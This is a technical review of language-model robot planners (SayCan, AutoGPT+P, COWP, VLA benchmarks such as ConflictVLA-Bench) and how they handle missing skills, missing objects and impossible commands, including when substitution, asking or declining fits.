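Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, describe SayCan, a planner for a one-armed kitchen robot. Its language model does not write steps freely. It gives every skill on the list a probability of being the right next step, and a separate estimate gives the probability that the skill would succeed from the robot's current situation. SayCan multiplies the two:

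score(*π*) = p(ℓ_*π* | *i*) × p(c_*π* | *s*, ℓ_*π*)

Here *i* is the instruction, *s* the current state, ℓ_*π* the name of skill *π* in words, and c_*π* the event that the skill succeeds. The robot performs the skill with the highest score, the software adds that skill to the prompt, and the scoring repeats. The plan ends when "done" has the highest score.

In the table's invented example, a user tells the robot to chop the onion. The robot can pick things up but has no skill for chopping.

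| Option | Right next step? | Chance of success | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the knife | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.315 |
| Pick up the onion | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Done | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.005 |

The robot fetches the knife. Neither chopping nor "I can't chop" is on the list, so neither gets a score. The 0.1 value for "done" is the one SayCan actually uses. With that value, "done" would score at most 0.1, below the knife's 0.315, even if the language model gave it a probability of 1. With a value of 1.0, "done" would still lose in this example, because it would score only 0.05.

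The robot might then bring the knife to the user, put it down and finish. Ahn and colleagues assume that putting something down always succeeds, so they set this skill's chance of success to 1.0. The planner can therefore choose "done" over this skill only if the language model rates "done" more than ten times as likely.

The estimated chance of success does help when the robot has a skill but can't currently use it. "Pick up the apple" scores low when no apple is in view, and the researchers gave "done" its small fixed value so that the plan would end when no skill was feasible. But the estimate can't lower the score of a skill the robot never had. The language model spreads its probabilities over the skills the robot does have, and some of them, like picking up the knife, are both related to the command and easy to perform.

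"Done" is also a poor substitute for declining because it looks the same after a success as after a failure. In the worked examples in SayCan's prompt, the robot always completes the task before it stops. Without any examples, the planner found the right steps for about half of 50 test commands, but it both found the right steps and ended the plan properly for only 10%. Since the planner needs examples to stop after finishing a task, it is unlikely to stop on its own when it can't start one.

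SayCan's design worked on feasible commands. In a mock kitchen, human raters accepted its plans for 84% of 101 commands, compared with 67% without the estimates of success and 74% for a version that matched freely written steps to the nearest skill. None of the commands called for the robot to decline, so these results don't show how often SayCan would improvise when it should stop.

### Asking to learn a skill

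Parakh, Fong and colleagues (2023), in *Lifelong Robot Learning with Human Assisted Language Planners*, let a planner request a skill missing from its list. GPT-4 controlled a robot arm by writing Python code that could find an object, pick it up, work out where to put it, and place it there. In the full system, GPT-4 could also call a function, "learn_skill", with a name for the skill it needed. A person then taught the robot the skill with ten demonstrations or fewer, and the system added it to its list for later tasks.

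The researchers compared this system with a version that had only the fixed list and received no human feedback.

| Command | With the fixed list | With "learn_skill" |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp the mug by the handle | Grips the mug by its rim | Grips the rim, then asks to learn a handle grip after a person points out the mistake |
| Place the bottle sideways in the container | Stands the bottle upright | Stands it upright, then asks to learn a sideways placement after a person points out the mistake |
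| Empty the sink, where a mug has a toy-sized obstacle inside | Moves the mug without emptying it | Reuses the handle grip and asks at once to learn how to tip the mug |

In the third task, the mug held a banana, which was small enough to fit but hard for the gripper to take out directly. With the fixed list, the robot's actions resembled the right ones every time. It grasped the mug and put the bottle in the container, so software that checks only whether each function ran without an error would not detect a problem. But the bottle needed to lie on its side because the container had to fit on a low shelf afterwards.

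For the first two commands, GPT-4 had "learn_skill" on its list but still used the wrong skill. It requested a new one only after a person described the result, for instance by saying that the robot had picked up the mug by the rim. Because the fixed-list version received no such feedback, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the extra function from the effect of the feedback. Even in the third task, the planner put the emptied mug back in the sink until the user objected.

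Parakh and colleagues also tested GPT-4 without a robot or human feedback, using handwritten scene descriptions. GPT-4 asked for a new skill in 91% of the cases that required one and correctly refrained in 87% of the cases that didn't. In the other 13% of cases that didn't, a user would have had to teach the robot something it could already do, an error similar to a false refusal but less serious. The newer models that Yeke and colleagues tested abstained far less often when a capability was missing. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but GPT-4 had an explicit option to ask for a skill, with examples of its use, and the newer models did not.

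The longer list also led to new errors. GPT-4 used newly learned skills correctly in 50% of cases when given only their names and in 75% when also given a short description. Its mistakes included calling a side grip when, according to the scene description, the bottle could not be reached from the side, and requesting the same skill again under a similar name.

A robot that asks to be taught a missing skill needs someone with time to teach it. Birr and colleagues' planner needs less from the user because it can ask a person to do the missing step once.

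### Skills that fail for now

Sometimes the robot has the skill but can't use it on this object or at this moment. SayCan had no direct way to learn that a step had failed. *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) added written feedback to the prompt, such as whether the last skill had succeeded and which objects were in view. Across 120 trials in a kitchen, including some where a person deliberately made a skill fail, the success rate rose from 31% for SayCan to 60% with both kinds of feedback.

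In one demonstration, a robot was told to put any two blocks in the purple bowl. It failed to lift a purple block that the researchers had made too heavy. After a person remarked that the block was too heavy, the planner proposed finding a lighter one and completed the task. This fully achieved the user's aim, because the command allowed any two blocks. If the user had asked for the purple block, the planner would have needed the user's consent to substitute another.

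The planner's response also depended largely on the person's remark. After a failed grasp, the feedback on success doesn't show whether the gripper slipped, in which case trying again makes sense, or the block will never move. The researchers report that such behaviour was inconsistent when the prompt contained no similar example, and that the planner sometimes ignored feedback and chose skills involving objects that weren't there.

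Waiting may be the right response when an appliance is in use. *ADAPT* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of simulated household tasks in which a microwave may be occupied, a plate already used or a cloth dirty, but the commands don't mention these problems. The researchers had to add a "wait" action to the planners they extended, which previously could only carry on or do something else.

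Their module runs before an action on an object whose state may change. A vision-language model compares the robot's current view with two reference pictures, one of a usable object and one of an unusable one. If the object is unusable, a language model suggests how to make it usable, for example by waiting or cleaning. The planner then returns to the postponed action, so the goal stays the same.

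In one task, the robot had to microwave an egg and put it on the countertop, but the microwave was busy. An existing planner, CAPEAM, kept repeating actions that could not work and failed after 797 steps. With the module, CAPEAM waited and finished in 206 steps.

In a comparison limited to tasks with an unusable object, the module raised CAPEAM's success rate from 6% to 28%. Hand-written rules given the simulator's true object states reached 46%, so misreading the images accounts for part of the remaining failures. In the main results, which cover all tasks in unfamiliar rooms, CAPEAM's success rate rose only from 19.4% to 21.1%. About half of those tasks involved an unusable object, so a 22-point gain on them should have raised the overall rate by about 11 points. The size of the improvement is therefore uncertain.

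SayCan completed none of the tasks in unfamiliar rooms and fewer than 1% of those in familiar ones, even though it had a list of visible objects from the simulator. Many of these tasks involved no unusable object, so SayCan must also have failed for other reasons.

Chen and colleagues kept only tasks that a classical planner could solve, so the robot could always complete the task after waiting or cleaning. The benchmark therefore tests whether a planner recovers from an obstacle, not whether it recognises that it should give up. A robot in front of a broken microwave would also need a rule for when to stop waiting and tell the user. In the main comparison, they switched the module on only for tasks with an unusable object, so the results don't show how often a robot would wait for a microwave that was free.

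### What models know about the robot's body

A skill's name gives the language model little information about the skill's limits. "Pick up" doesn't indicate whether the robot can lift a full crate as well as a sponge, how far its arm extends, or whether it has a second hand to hold a door open. SayCan's estimates supply some of this information, but more for some skills than for others. SayCan learns its estimate for picking something up from the robot's own attempts, but bases its estimate for moving to a place only on distance.

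*PhysVLM* (2025) includes a benchmark that tests whether vision-language models can combine what they see with what a particular robot arm can reach. It compares models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, and one part uses real robots that were not in its own model's training data. The benchmark also includes planning tasks of the form "Pick A into B", which are closer to household commands. A model that correctly says an arm can't reach a cup may still write a plan to fetch the cup when it isn't asked about reach, so scores on reach questions don't measure how often a model declines commands it can't carry out. A geometric calculation can also answer many questions about reach without the language model.

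The evidence on weight and the number of arms is weaker. In *Inner Monologue*, the planner received feedback that the block was too heavy only after the robot had tried and failed to lift it. In a demonstration by Ahn and colleagues, the one-armed robot took a bag of rice chips out of a drawer, put it on the counter, closed the drawer and picked the bag up again. This plan suits a robot with one arm, but one success with a short list of skills doesn't show that the language model produced the plan because the robot had only one arm.

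### Achieving the aim or only resembling it

An improvisation achieves the user's aim if it ends in a state the command asked for, whichever skills the robot used. Putting two lighter blocks in the bowl meets this test, and so does getting an egg to the countertop late. Holding a mug by the rim doesn't, even though the robot performed most of the right movements.

Loosely worded requests are harder to judge. When a user said "I spilled my drink, can you help?", SayCan's plan was to find a sponge, pick it up, bring it to the user and finish. The robot had no skill for wiping, so the user still had to clean up, but the sponge was a reasonable response to a request for help. If the command had been to wipe up the spill, the same plan would have left the spill there and still ended with "done". The plan in the onion example has the same defect. The knife may be useful to someone willing to do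 the chopping, but the user needs to be told that the robot won't do it.

Some of SayCan's test commands show how easily a success rate can hide such a difference. They include "compost the apple" and "recycle the coke can", but the only bin among the robot's five known locations was a trash can. The paper also gives a version of each command that spells out the steps, and the one for composting the apple says to pick it up and move it to the trash. In the mock kitchen, raters accepted the plans for all 15 commands in the group that included composting and recycling. The apple presumably left the counter as the user wanted, but it went into the trash, which composting is meant to avoid.

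## When is another object a good answer?

A user who asks for a glass may be happy with a cup, but putting an apple in the trash is a poor substitute for composting it. A planner that makes such swaps has to find candidates and recognise when none is good enough. Researchers have built several systems that find candidates, and these differ most in whether they can also reject them all.

### Finding a substitute

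Birr and colleagues made substitution one of four tools in their planner, AutoGPT+P. The software keeps a record of the objects the robot has seen, their affordances, the places it could still explore and any substitutes it has already found. A language model reads this record and the command, then picks a tool.

| Tool | What it does |
|---|---|
| Plan | The language model writes a goal, and a classical planner works out the steps |
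| Partial Plan | The same, but the prompt allows an incomplete goal |
| Explore | The robot goes to a new place and adds what it sees to the record |
| Suggest Alternative | The software picks an object from the scene to replace a missing one |

The result goes into the record, and the language model picks a tool again. The loop ends when Plan produces a complete plan or when the model picks no tool, which counts as a failure. In one test, a user told a humanoid robot "Give me a glass". The model picked Explore, and the robot found a coffee cup and a box of milk on a table. The model then picked Suggest Alternative, which returned the coffee cup. Finally, it picked Plan, which produced three steps: grasp the cup, go to the user and hand it over.

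Suggest Alternative relies on a table of affordances that ChatGPT fills in beforehand by answering yes-or-no questions about each kind of object, such as whether people can drink from it. In a test on 70 kinds of object, 87% of the affordances that GPT-4 assigned were correct, and it found 91% of those in the reference answers. When an object is missing, the software uses the table as follows:

1. It asks the language model which of the missing object's affordances matter for the task.
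2. It drops every object in the scene that lacks any of these affordances.
3. From the affordances that matter, it picks the one that the fewest objects in the scene have.
4. It asks the language model which remaining object is most similar to the missing one with respect to that affordance.

Suppose the user wants a glass of water, but the scene contains only a cup, a mug, a vase and a sponge. Two affordances matter, holding liquid and being made to drink from. The second is rarer, because the cup, the mug and the vase all hold liquid but only the cup and the mug are made to drink from. The language model therefore has to pick whichever of those two is more like a glass for drinking. Birr and colleagues prefer the rarest affordance as a rule of thumb, because they assume it is the most relevant one.

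The pseudocode in their paper has a different filter from the text. If A(*o*) stands for the affordances of an object *o*, *m* for the missing object and R for the affordances that matter, the two filters are:

text: keep *o* if R ⊆ A(*o*)

pseudocode: keep *o* if A(*o*) ⊆ A(*m*)

In the pseudocode, the second filter keeps any object whose affordances are all shared by a glass. It would keep a pebble that the robot can only grasp, since a glass can also be grasped, but remove a cup that had even one affordance a glass lacks. The description in the text fits the filter's purpose, so the pseudocode is probably a mistake.

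Birr and colleagues compared this procedure with asking the language model directly for the best replacement. The table gives the share of scenarios in which each method named an acceptable object.

| Objects in the scene | GPT-3.5, plain question | GPT-3.5, affordances | GPT-4, plain question | GPT-4, affordances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
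| 70 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

The procedure helped most when a weak model faced a long list of objects. The fractions are consistent with 30 scenarios for each scene size, which would mean that GPT-3.5 got 14 more right with 70 objects, while GPT-4 got four more right with either 20 or 70. GPT-4 gained nothing with five objects. These 2024 results used models from June 2023, and a current model might gain less, or nothing.

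Affordances were useful when software used them to shorten the list of candidates. But in a separate test on SayCan's commands, where GPT-4 wrote the plans itself, adding the objects' affordances to its prompt lowered its success rate from 66% to 59%. Birr and colleagues suspect that the extra text, almost half of the prompt, distracted the model.

With GPT-4, the whole system succeeded on 79% of 150 tasks, including 77% of the 30 that called for a substitute. The rate on those 30 tasks was 70% when the robot had seen only its starting location and had to explore. With GPT-3.5, the overall rate was 25%. Unsuitable suggestions caused most of the failures on the substitution tasks, but the language model also had trouble deciding when to look for a substitute. When a user asked for "a cup of water" and a coffee cup was on the table, the model kept calling Suggest Alternative to replace the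 coffee cup.

### Rejecting every candidate

Birr and colleagues define the problem of suggesting an alternative as a function:

AlternativeSuggestion: commands × missing objects → objects in the scene

The function always returns an object in the scene, so it cannot indicate that none is suitable. If no object passes the filter, the software falls back on the plain question, a less accurate method, despite the affordances having just indicated that the scene contains no good substitute. Every test scenario came with a list of acceptable alternatives, so the success rates measure how well the procedure finds a substitute when one exists.

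Later stages catch some bad suggestions. If the user wants a glass of water and the scene contains only a sponge and a box of screws, the classical planner should find no way to pour water into either. But if the user has only said "Give me a glass", the goal becomes for the user to be holding the box of screws. The robot can achieve that, so the planner would not reject it.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Integrating Action Knowledge and LLMs for Task Planning and Situation Handling*, describe a planner called COWP that can reject every candidate. A classical planner first makes an ordinary plan, such as filling a cup at the tap and taking it to the table. For each action, COWP asks GPT-3 whether it is suitable given what the robot has found, such as a broken cup. If GPT-3 answers no, COWP adds a condition to the formal model, in this case one that rules out filling a broken cup,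 and the planner tries again.

If the planner now finds no plan, COWP asks GPT-3 about the other available objects one at a time, for example whether it is suitable for a robot to fill a bowl with water. For each yes, COWP adds that use of the object to the formal model. If this makes several plans possible, COWP asks GPT-3 to pick the most suitable object. If no approved use leads to a plan, COWP reports "no solution".

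The two systems therefore rely on different questions. "Which of these is closest to a glass?" has an answer in any scene with at least one object, but the answer to "Is this suitable?" can be no for every object. Performance dropped when Ding and colleagues replaced "suitable" with "possible" or "recommended". They mention that GPT-3 might suggest drinking from a pan, which is possible, but they count such a plan as a failure because people rarely do it.

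To test COWP, researchers asked 112 people what could go wrong in twelve dining tasks and collected 1,085 valid answers, such as a dusty glass or a locked kitchen door. In simulation, COWP completed 67.8% of the tasks, compared with 44.3% for the classical planner alone and 61.8% for ProgPrompt, in which a language model writes the plan as program code. COWP resolved 36.9% of the problems it encountered, compared with 30.1% for ProgPrompt. It did best at setting the table, where it resolved about 70% of the problems, because many involved missing objects and the robot could easily find other tableware. It resolved only 18% of the problems in washing a glass, where the robot could do nothing about many of them, such as a power cut.

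"No solution" is the right answer to a power cut, but these scores don't credit it because they count only completed tasks and resolved problems. The scores therefore don't show how often COWP reported "no solution" correctly, or how often it did so when a good substitute was available. COWP also relies on GPT-3 to determine what is suitable. With the weakest model tested, it kept serving water in dirty cups.

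*REPLAN* (Skreta, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) also replaces an unlisted object with the closest one available, but it does this in the explanation of a failure and leaves the user's request unchanged. When the robot arm fails at a step, a vision-language model looks at the scene and explains what is in the way. It may call an object by a name that the robot's software doesn't recognise, so a language model checks each explanation against the list of known objects and replaces any unlisted object with the closest one on the list.

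If the explanation mentions a teapot in front of the microwave and the list contains a kettle, the rewrite corrects the object's name. But if the obstacle is a towel that isn't on the list, the rewrite names a different object as the obstacle, and the robot may move that one instead. The prompt permits only listed objects, so here too the language model cannot answer that none of them fits.

The robot completed 86% of its runs on eight simulated tasks, and about 67% when the researchers removed the language-model checks. Those checks also deleted unnecessary steps from plans, so the difference doesn't show how much the rewriting contributed. REPLAN treats a task as impossible after a set number of failed plans. Skreta and colleagues warn that a failure of the arm's motion control can make a feasible task look impossible, which would lead the robot to refuse it wrongly. All eight tasks had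 a solution, so the experiment doesn't test whether the system gives up when it should.

### Keeping the original object

A substitute isn't always necessary. In a demonstration by Ding and colleagues, a robot went to fetch a cup for drinking water and found a knife, a fork and a spoon in it. GPT-3 judged the cup unsuitable and accepted a bowl instead, so the robot brought a bowl to the table. A person would more likely have tipped the cutlery out and brought the cup.

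In *Affordance-Based Reasoning in Robot Task Planning*, Awaad, Kraetzschmar and Hertzberg (2013) asked when a robot should wash a dirty glass and when it should use a mug instead. They proposed a planner that follows recipes written by people, such as the steps for watering plants with a watering can, and records why a recipe fails. If an object is missing, the planner looks for a substitute. It chooses between alternatives based on their affordances (the actions they allow), how close they are and what the user prefers.

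The first candidates to replace a missing object are other objects that people use for the same task. For a glass, one candidate is a mug. For a watering can, one is a garden hose, but a hose is no use indoors, although a watering can may well replace a hose outdoors. Awaad and colleagues therefore also compared objects' physical features, weighting each feature by its importance for the task. For watering plants, holding water matters most, followed by a handle and a spout, and colour doesn't matter. The closest match to a watering can is then a tea kettle.

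They also considered substituting the action. If an object is too heavy to lift, the robot could push it to its destination, as long as both places allow this. The relevant similarity is then between the effects of the two actions.

Their 2013 paper is a research plan without results. In *Finding Ways to Get the Job Done*, Awaad, Kraetzschmar and Hertzberg (2014) evaluated the approach on two household tasks and reported that it found appropriate substitutions. Two tasks are too few to show how well it would work on others. Awaad (2025) continued this work in a doctoral thesis on object substitution by household robots.

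A robot can also keep the original object by getting help from a person. In AutoGPT+P, the classical planner looks for the cheapest plan, and the cost of each action depends on who performs it. With the example values that Birr and colleagues give, the total is:

cost = 1 × robot actions + 1000 × human actions

Suppose a user wants some milk and the robot can't open the box. If each robot action counts as 1 and each user action as 1,000, the plan with the lowest total has the user open the box and the robot pick it up and pour, for a total of 1,002. If the robot could open the box itself, the total would be 3. With these weights, the robot would perform up to 999 extra actions to save the user one, so in practice it asks for help only if no other plan exists. A user who would rather help than wait could give user actions a lower weight.

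The costs don't affect whether the robot accepts a substitute, because the software replaces the missing glass with a cup before the planner compares plans. The planner therefore never compares handing over the cup with asking the user to get a glass from the next room.

### Opposite scores for the same cup

Researchers disagree about what a planner should do when an object is missing, and their benchmarks reflect this. Suppose a user asks for a glass of water in a scene with a cup but no glass. The table shows how three possible responses would score under three sets of rules.

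| Response | Birr and colleagues, substitution test | Chakraborty and colleagues, object removed | Yeke and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the cup without comment | Right | Wrong, though it invents nothing | Wrong |
| Offers the cup and waits | Right, since only the choice of object counts | Right only if the written goal is empty | Right |
| Declines | Wrong | Right | Right |

Each rule suits the cases its researchers had in mind. Birr and colleagues wrote scenarios that had an acceptable alternative. Chakraborty and colleagues' rule works for a missing washing machine, which has no good replacement in most homes, but it gives a sensible substitute, such as a cup, the same mark as a poor one, such as a running shower.

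A planner that always substitutes could do very well on the first benchmark and very badly on the second, and one that always declines would do the reverse. Neither score measures whether the planner can tell when a substitute is acceptable. A better test would give it the same command in two scenes, one with a cup and one with nothing better than a bucket, and count a success only if it uses or offers the cup in the first and declines in the second. Researchers could easily adapt Birr and colleagues' 70-object scenes for this by deleting every object listed as an acceptable alternative and running each scenario again.

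The existing scores also depend on who decides what is acceptable. Birr and colleagues used a list fixed in advance. Ding and colleagues had six volunteers, all graduate students in engineering, judge the plans. The volunteers could rule out a pan as a substitute for a glass, but they were judging on someone else's behalf, and whether a user accepts a cup depends partly on why that user wanted a glass.

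### What makes a substitute acceptable

A substitute must first of all be able to do the job. A cup holds water as well as a glass does. The toy apple that GPT-5.4 handed over in place of a real one looks like an apple but can't be eaten. Checking an object's listed affordances is a good way to test this, but only for the functions on the list.

A user with a headache might ask for ibuprofen when the robot can find only paracetamol. Both are small tablets that a person can pick up and swallow. Birr and colleagues' list of affordances covers whether a human can safely consume an object, but not what a tablet treats or who shouldn't take it. By those affordances, paracetamol is a perfect match for ibuprofen, and so is a tablet for high blood pressure. A language model contains more information about medicines than the list does and might flag the problem at the last step, but the procedure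 uses it only to choose the most similar object.

Even an object with the right function can fail to serve the user's purpose. When Birr and colleagues told their robot "I want a glass of water" in a room with a coffee cup and a box of milk, the planner replaced the glass with the cup and the water with the milk. It produced the same plan for "I want to drink water" and "I am thirsty". Milk is a fair answer to "I am thirsty", which doesn't name a drink, but a doubtful one when the user asks for water, and it is no use to someone who wants to wash down a tablet or can't digest milk.

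Often the command doesn't reveal the purpose. A user who says "Give me a glass" may want to drink, to put a flower in water or to catch a spider while keeping it in sight, and an opaque cup won't work for the spider. Some users want one particular object. Awaad and colleagues mention someone who takes tea only in a favourite cup, and a household that allows only the blue cloths for cleaning bathrooms. Any other cup or cloth has the same affordances, so the robot has to learn such rules from the people it works for.

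Whether a swap is safe depends on the particular object and user. AutoGPT+P assigns affordances to kinds of object, so a cracked cup still counts as something to drink from. Ding and colleagues' system can take the crack into account if the robot has noticed it. With medicines, a camera can't show most of the important facts. Paracetamol is safe for most people at the recommended dose, but the user may already have taken a cold remedy that contains it. Replacing paracetamol with ibuprofen could harm someone with a stomach ulcer.

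A wrong substitute matters less when the user can undo it. A user who is brought the wrong cup can hand it back and loses only a minute. Awaad and colleagues suggest putting a drink on a magazine when there is no coaster, which protects the table but may leave a ring on the magazine. With paracetamol, a robot that puts the packet on the table and says what it is takes a much smaller risk than one that drops two tablets into the user's hand, because the user can still refuse the packet but can't undo swallowing the tablets.

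When the robot should mention a swap also depends on how easily the user can undo it. In Ding and colleagues' demonstration, the robot explained on delivery that it had brought a bowl because the cup was occupied. AutoGPT+P puts its suggestion of a cup in the software's own record. The published plans contain no step in which the user approves the suggestion, so unless someone adds one, the robot makes the swap without telling the user. Birr and colleagues list the user's ability to change or stop a plan as future work.

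A simple rule would have the robot ask first if

p × L > c

where p is the chance that the user would reject the substitute, L the cost of putting the mistake right, and c the cost of interrupting the user with a question. Suppose one user in ten would reject the cup, that exchanging it takes 60 seconds, and that a question costs the user 10 seconds. Then p × L is 6 seconds, less than the cost of asking, and the robot may as well bring the cup and say why. If the user is known to insist on one particular cup, p might be 0.9, and p × L rises to 54 seconds, so the robot should ask. A planner would have to estimate p from a command that may not reveal the purpose, so it should lean towards asking when L is large.

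For medicines L can be a stay in hospital, so under the rule the robot should ask even if p is tiny. But asking isn't enough here, because the rule works only if the user can judge the substitute. Most people can tell whether a cup will do, but someone with a headache may accept the paracetamol without remembering the cold remedy, and offering it by name makes this more likely. A more cautious robot would report that it can't find any ibuprofen and leave the choice of another medicine to the user or a pharmacist.

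## Do models that output movements directly stop when the premise is false?

A vision-language-action model (VLA) usually outputs only movement, so it has no way to report that an object is missing. In LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks, each VLA output is seven numbers. Six control how the arm moves and turns, and the seventh opens or closes the gripper. The model keeps producing these outputs until the task is complete or time runs out.

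A VLA could still keep the arm in place by outputting values close to zero. But it learns by imitating recorded demonstrations, which ordinarily show someone carrying out a command, so the training data has no examples of the arm staying still after a command unless the developers add them.

### Impossible commands for eight models

Hou, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ConflictVLA-Bench*, tested how VLAs respond to impossible commands. They took 40 LIBERO tasks and, without changing the scenes, altered the commands so that each relied on something false. After checks by software and by hand, they kept 1,413 altered commands. They gave each command both alone and with an added instruction to check its premises, making 2,826 tasks. Eight models attempted every task from five starting arrangements.

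Each run with an altered command is paired with a run in which the same model receives the original, valid command in the same starting arrangement. If the model completes the valid task but not the altered one, a general inability to do the task can't explain the difference.

The table shows the four kinds of conflict, with invented examples that all alter the command "Put the bowl on the plate". The rates are averages over the eight models, without the added instruction. The original goal is the result of carrying out the unaltered command, here a bowl on the plate.

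| Conflict | Example | Original goal still completed (%) | Drop from valid runs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The command contradicts itself | "Put the bowl on the plate without moving the bowl" | 69.9 | 20.6 |
| The named object is absent or cannot be identified | "Put the teapot on the plate", with no teapot | 64.3 | 25.5 |
| A stated spatial relation is false | "Take the bowl out of the drawer and put it on the plate", with the bowl on the table | 51.0 | 38.7 |
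| The action is physically impossible | "Put the plate inside the bowl", with a plate too wide to fit | 46.6 | 45.0 |

The absent-object case most closely matches the missing washing machine. In almost two thirds of runs, a user who asked for a teapot on the plate would find a bowl there instead, which is silent substitution.

Completing the original goal is worse in some rows of the table than in others. A user who wrongly thinks the bowl is in the drawer probably still wants it on the plate, so it is reasonable for the robot to take it from the table. A contradictory command may also contain the original request. The rates for absent objects and impossible actions are therefore better evidence of a fault than the other two rates.

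### How the arm moves when the task fails

A robot that doesn't complete the original goal may have stopped, or it may have gone for the bowl and dropped it. Task success can't distinguish the two, so Hou and colleagues also compare the movements in each pair of runs. They use three measures, all limited to the range from 0 to 100%:

approach = distance closed to the original target in the conflict run ÷ distance closed in the valid run

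path similarity = exp(−average distance between the two paths ÷ 10 cm)

reduced movement = 1 − (average size of actions in the conflict run ÷ average size in the valid run)

Suppose the gripper starts 40 cm from the bowl and comes within 2 cm of it in the valid run, but only within 10 cm after the request for a teapot. It has moved 30 cm closer instead of 38 cm, so its approach is 79%. If its actions are on average 90% as large as in the valid run, its reduced movement is 10%. An arm that never moved would score 0% for approach and 100% for reduced movement.

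To measure path similarity, the researchers first align the two paths, so that a slower arm on the same route isn't penalised for its speed. They calculate it for the whole run and for the first 20 actions. The table gives the score for the first 20 actions, again without the instruction to check premises.

| Model | Valid task completed (%) | Original goal completed under conflict (%) | Approach (%) | Early path similarity (%) | Reduced movement (%) |
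|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 78.7 | 22.5 | 76.5 | 78.4 | 27.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98.3 | 71.1 | 89.4 | 88.6 | 6.7 |
| π0 | 93.1 | 57.6 | 86.9 | 83.8 | 8.0 |
| π0-FAST | 83.4 | 44.8 | 85.2 | 88.6 | 10.2 |
| π0.5 | 94.5 | 77.2 | 89.1 | 85.9 | 6.9 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 92.1 | 63.2 | 86.9 | 86.6 | 10.1 |
| VLA-JEPA | 99.0 | 69.1 | 89.6 | 87.6 | 13.2 |
| UniVLA | 84.1 | 59.5 | 88.5 | 88.6 | 9.5 |

Under conflict, the models' completion rates for the original goal range from 22.5% to 77.2%. OpenVLA's rate is by far the lowest, but that alone overstates its caution, because its arm still covered about three quarters of the usual distance to the target and its movements shrank by little more than a quarter.

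Hou and colleagues call this pattern "failed persistence", meaning that the robot keeps acting towards the original goal but doesn't complete it. To isolate it, they look only at pairs in which the model completed the valid task and failed the altered one. These made up between 23.0% (π0.5) and 76.7% (OpenVLA) of the pairs with a successful valid run. In them, average approach was still between 58.6% and 74.1%, depending on the model, and reduced movement was only between 13.3% and 37.0%. Because reduced movement is averaged over the whole run, these low values also mean that the arms did not typically start towards the target and then stop.

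Early path similarity in the failed runs was between 65.3% and 84.5%, but this is weaker evidence than it appears because an arm may not move far in 20 actions, which limits how much two paths can differ. If the arm in the valid run covered 10 cm in a straight line at an even pace, an arm that never moved would still score at least 61%. The main evidence for failed persistence is therefore approach and reduced movement.

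Results vary widely within each model, and Hou and colleagues warn against counting every failure as persistence. In the top quarter of failed runs, however, the arm made at least about 90% of its usual approach. Some of this movement may be legitimate, because some commands in the benchmark have several steps, only one of which is impossible. A robot that did the possible steps would also approach the original target.

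The released models had all been adapted to LIBERO, so the scenes resembled their training data. The rates may differ in homes that are not in the training data.

An earlier benchmark, ICBench (Zhang and colleagues, 2026), also gave VLAs commands that contradicted the scene, to test whether they went on with the task that the scene suggested. According to Hou and colleagues, ICBench supplements task outcomes with representative trajectories, whereas their own benchmark pairs every conflict run with a valid one.

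### Asking the model to check first

For half of the 2,826 tasks, the researchers began the command with a request to check whether its premises were true and not to act if they weren't. They added the same request to the valid commands to see whether it changed the model's behaviour only when a premise was false.

| Model | Change in original goals completed under conflict (points) | Change in valid tasks completed (points) |
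|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | −5.4 | −20.2 |
| π0-FAST | −20.8 | −38.8 |

Relative to its rate without the request, OpenVLA lost about a quarter of its completions under either kind of command, and π0-FAST lost about 46%. The request therefore made these two models less likely to complete either kind of command, but no more selective. The other six changed less, or in the opposite direction. None of the eight improved on all four measures, which were approach, the two versions of path similarity, and reduced movement.

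A similar request worked much better on two of the models that Yeke and colleagues tested, which can write that something is missing. A paragraph about premises before the command is unfamiliar input for a VLA trained on short commands such as "Put the bowl on the plate". This could explain the general loss of skill, but the experiment doesn't test it.

### Scenes that give the task away

One possible cause lies in the way robotics laboratories collect data. An operator typically sets up a scene and repeats one task in it many times. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, argue that a network can then learn the task from the picture and has little use for the command. They write the choice of an action *a*, given a picture *v* and a command ℓ, as

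π(*a* | *v*, ℓ) = p(*a* | *v*) × p(ℓ | *a*, *v*) ÷ p(ℓ | *v*)

The term p(*a* | *v*) gives how likely each action is in a scene, whatever the command. The other two terms adjust this for how well the action fits the command. If every picture of a closed cabinet in the training data comes with "open the cabinet", the picture already determines the command. Knowing the action then doesn't help predict the command, so the two terms cancel and only p(*a* | *v*) is left.

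The same argument limits how much the command can matter. Once the picture is known, commands and actions can't share more information than H(ℓ | *v*), the uncertainty about the command that remains after looking at the picture. This uncertainty is zero with one task per scene, and log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, with ten equally common tasks per scene.

To test the idea, Lian and colleagues trained a model on pictures and movements, without commands. It succeeded in 44.6% of runs on 24 tasks from RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen benchmark, compared with 47.8% for the version trained with commands. On three of LIBERO's four groups of tasks, it came within eight percentage points of the version with commands. The fourth group, LIBERO-Goal, uses one scene for ten different tasks, and success there fell from 97.4% with commands to 9.8% without them. A robot that always did the same task would score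 about 10%.

These results show that a network could do well on many tasks without the command, but not that ordinary VLAs work this way. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence from finished models that had been trained with commands. In one test, the models received no command. In another, called LIBERO-CF, the command was for a different task that was feasible in the same scene, such as moving an object that had only been part of the background. The table compares these results with those of Hou and colleagues for impossible commands. Every figure is the percentage of runs in which the robot completed the scene's original task.

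| Model | Usual command | No command | Different feasible command | Impossible command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 71.1 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 18.5 | 45.0 | 57.6 |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 51.7 | 60.9 | 77.2 |

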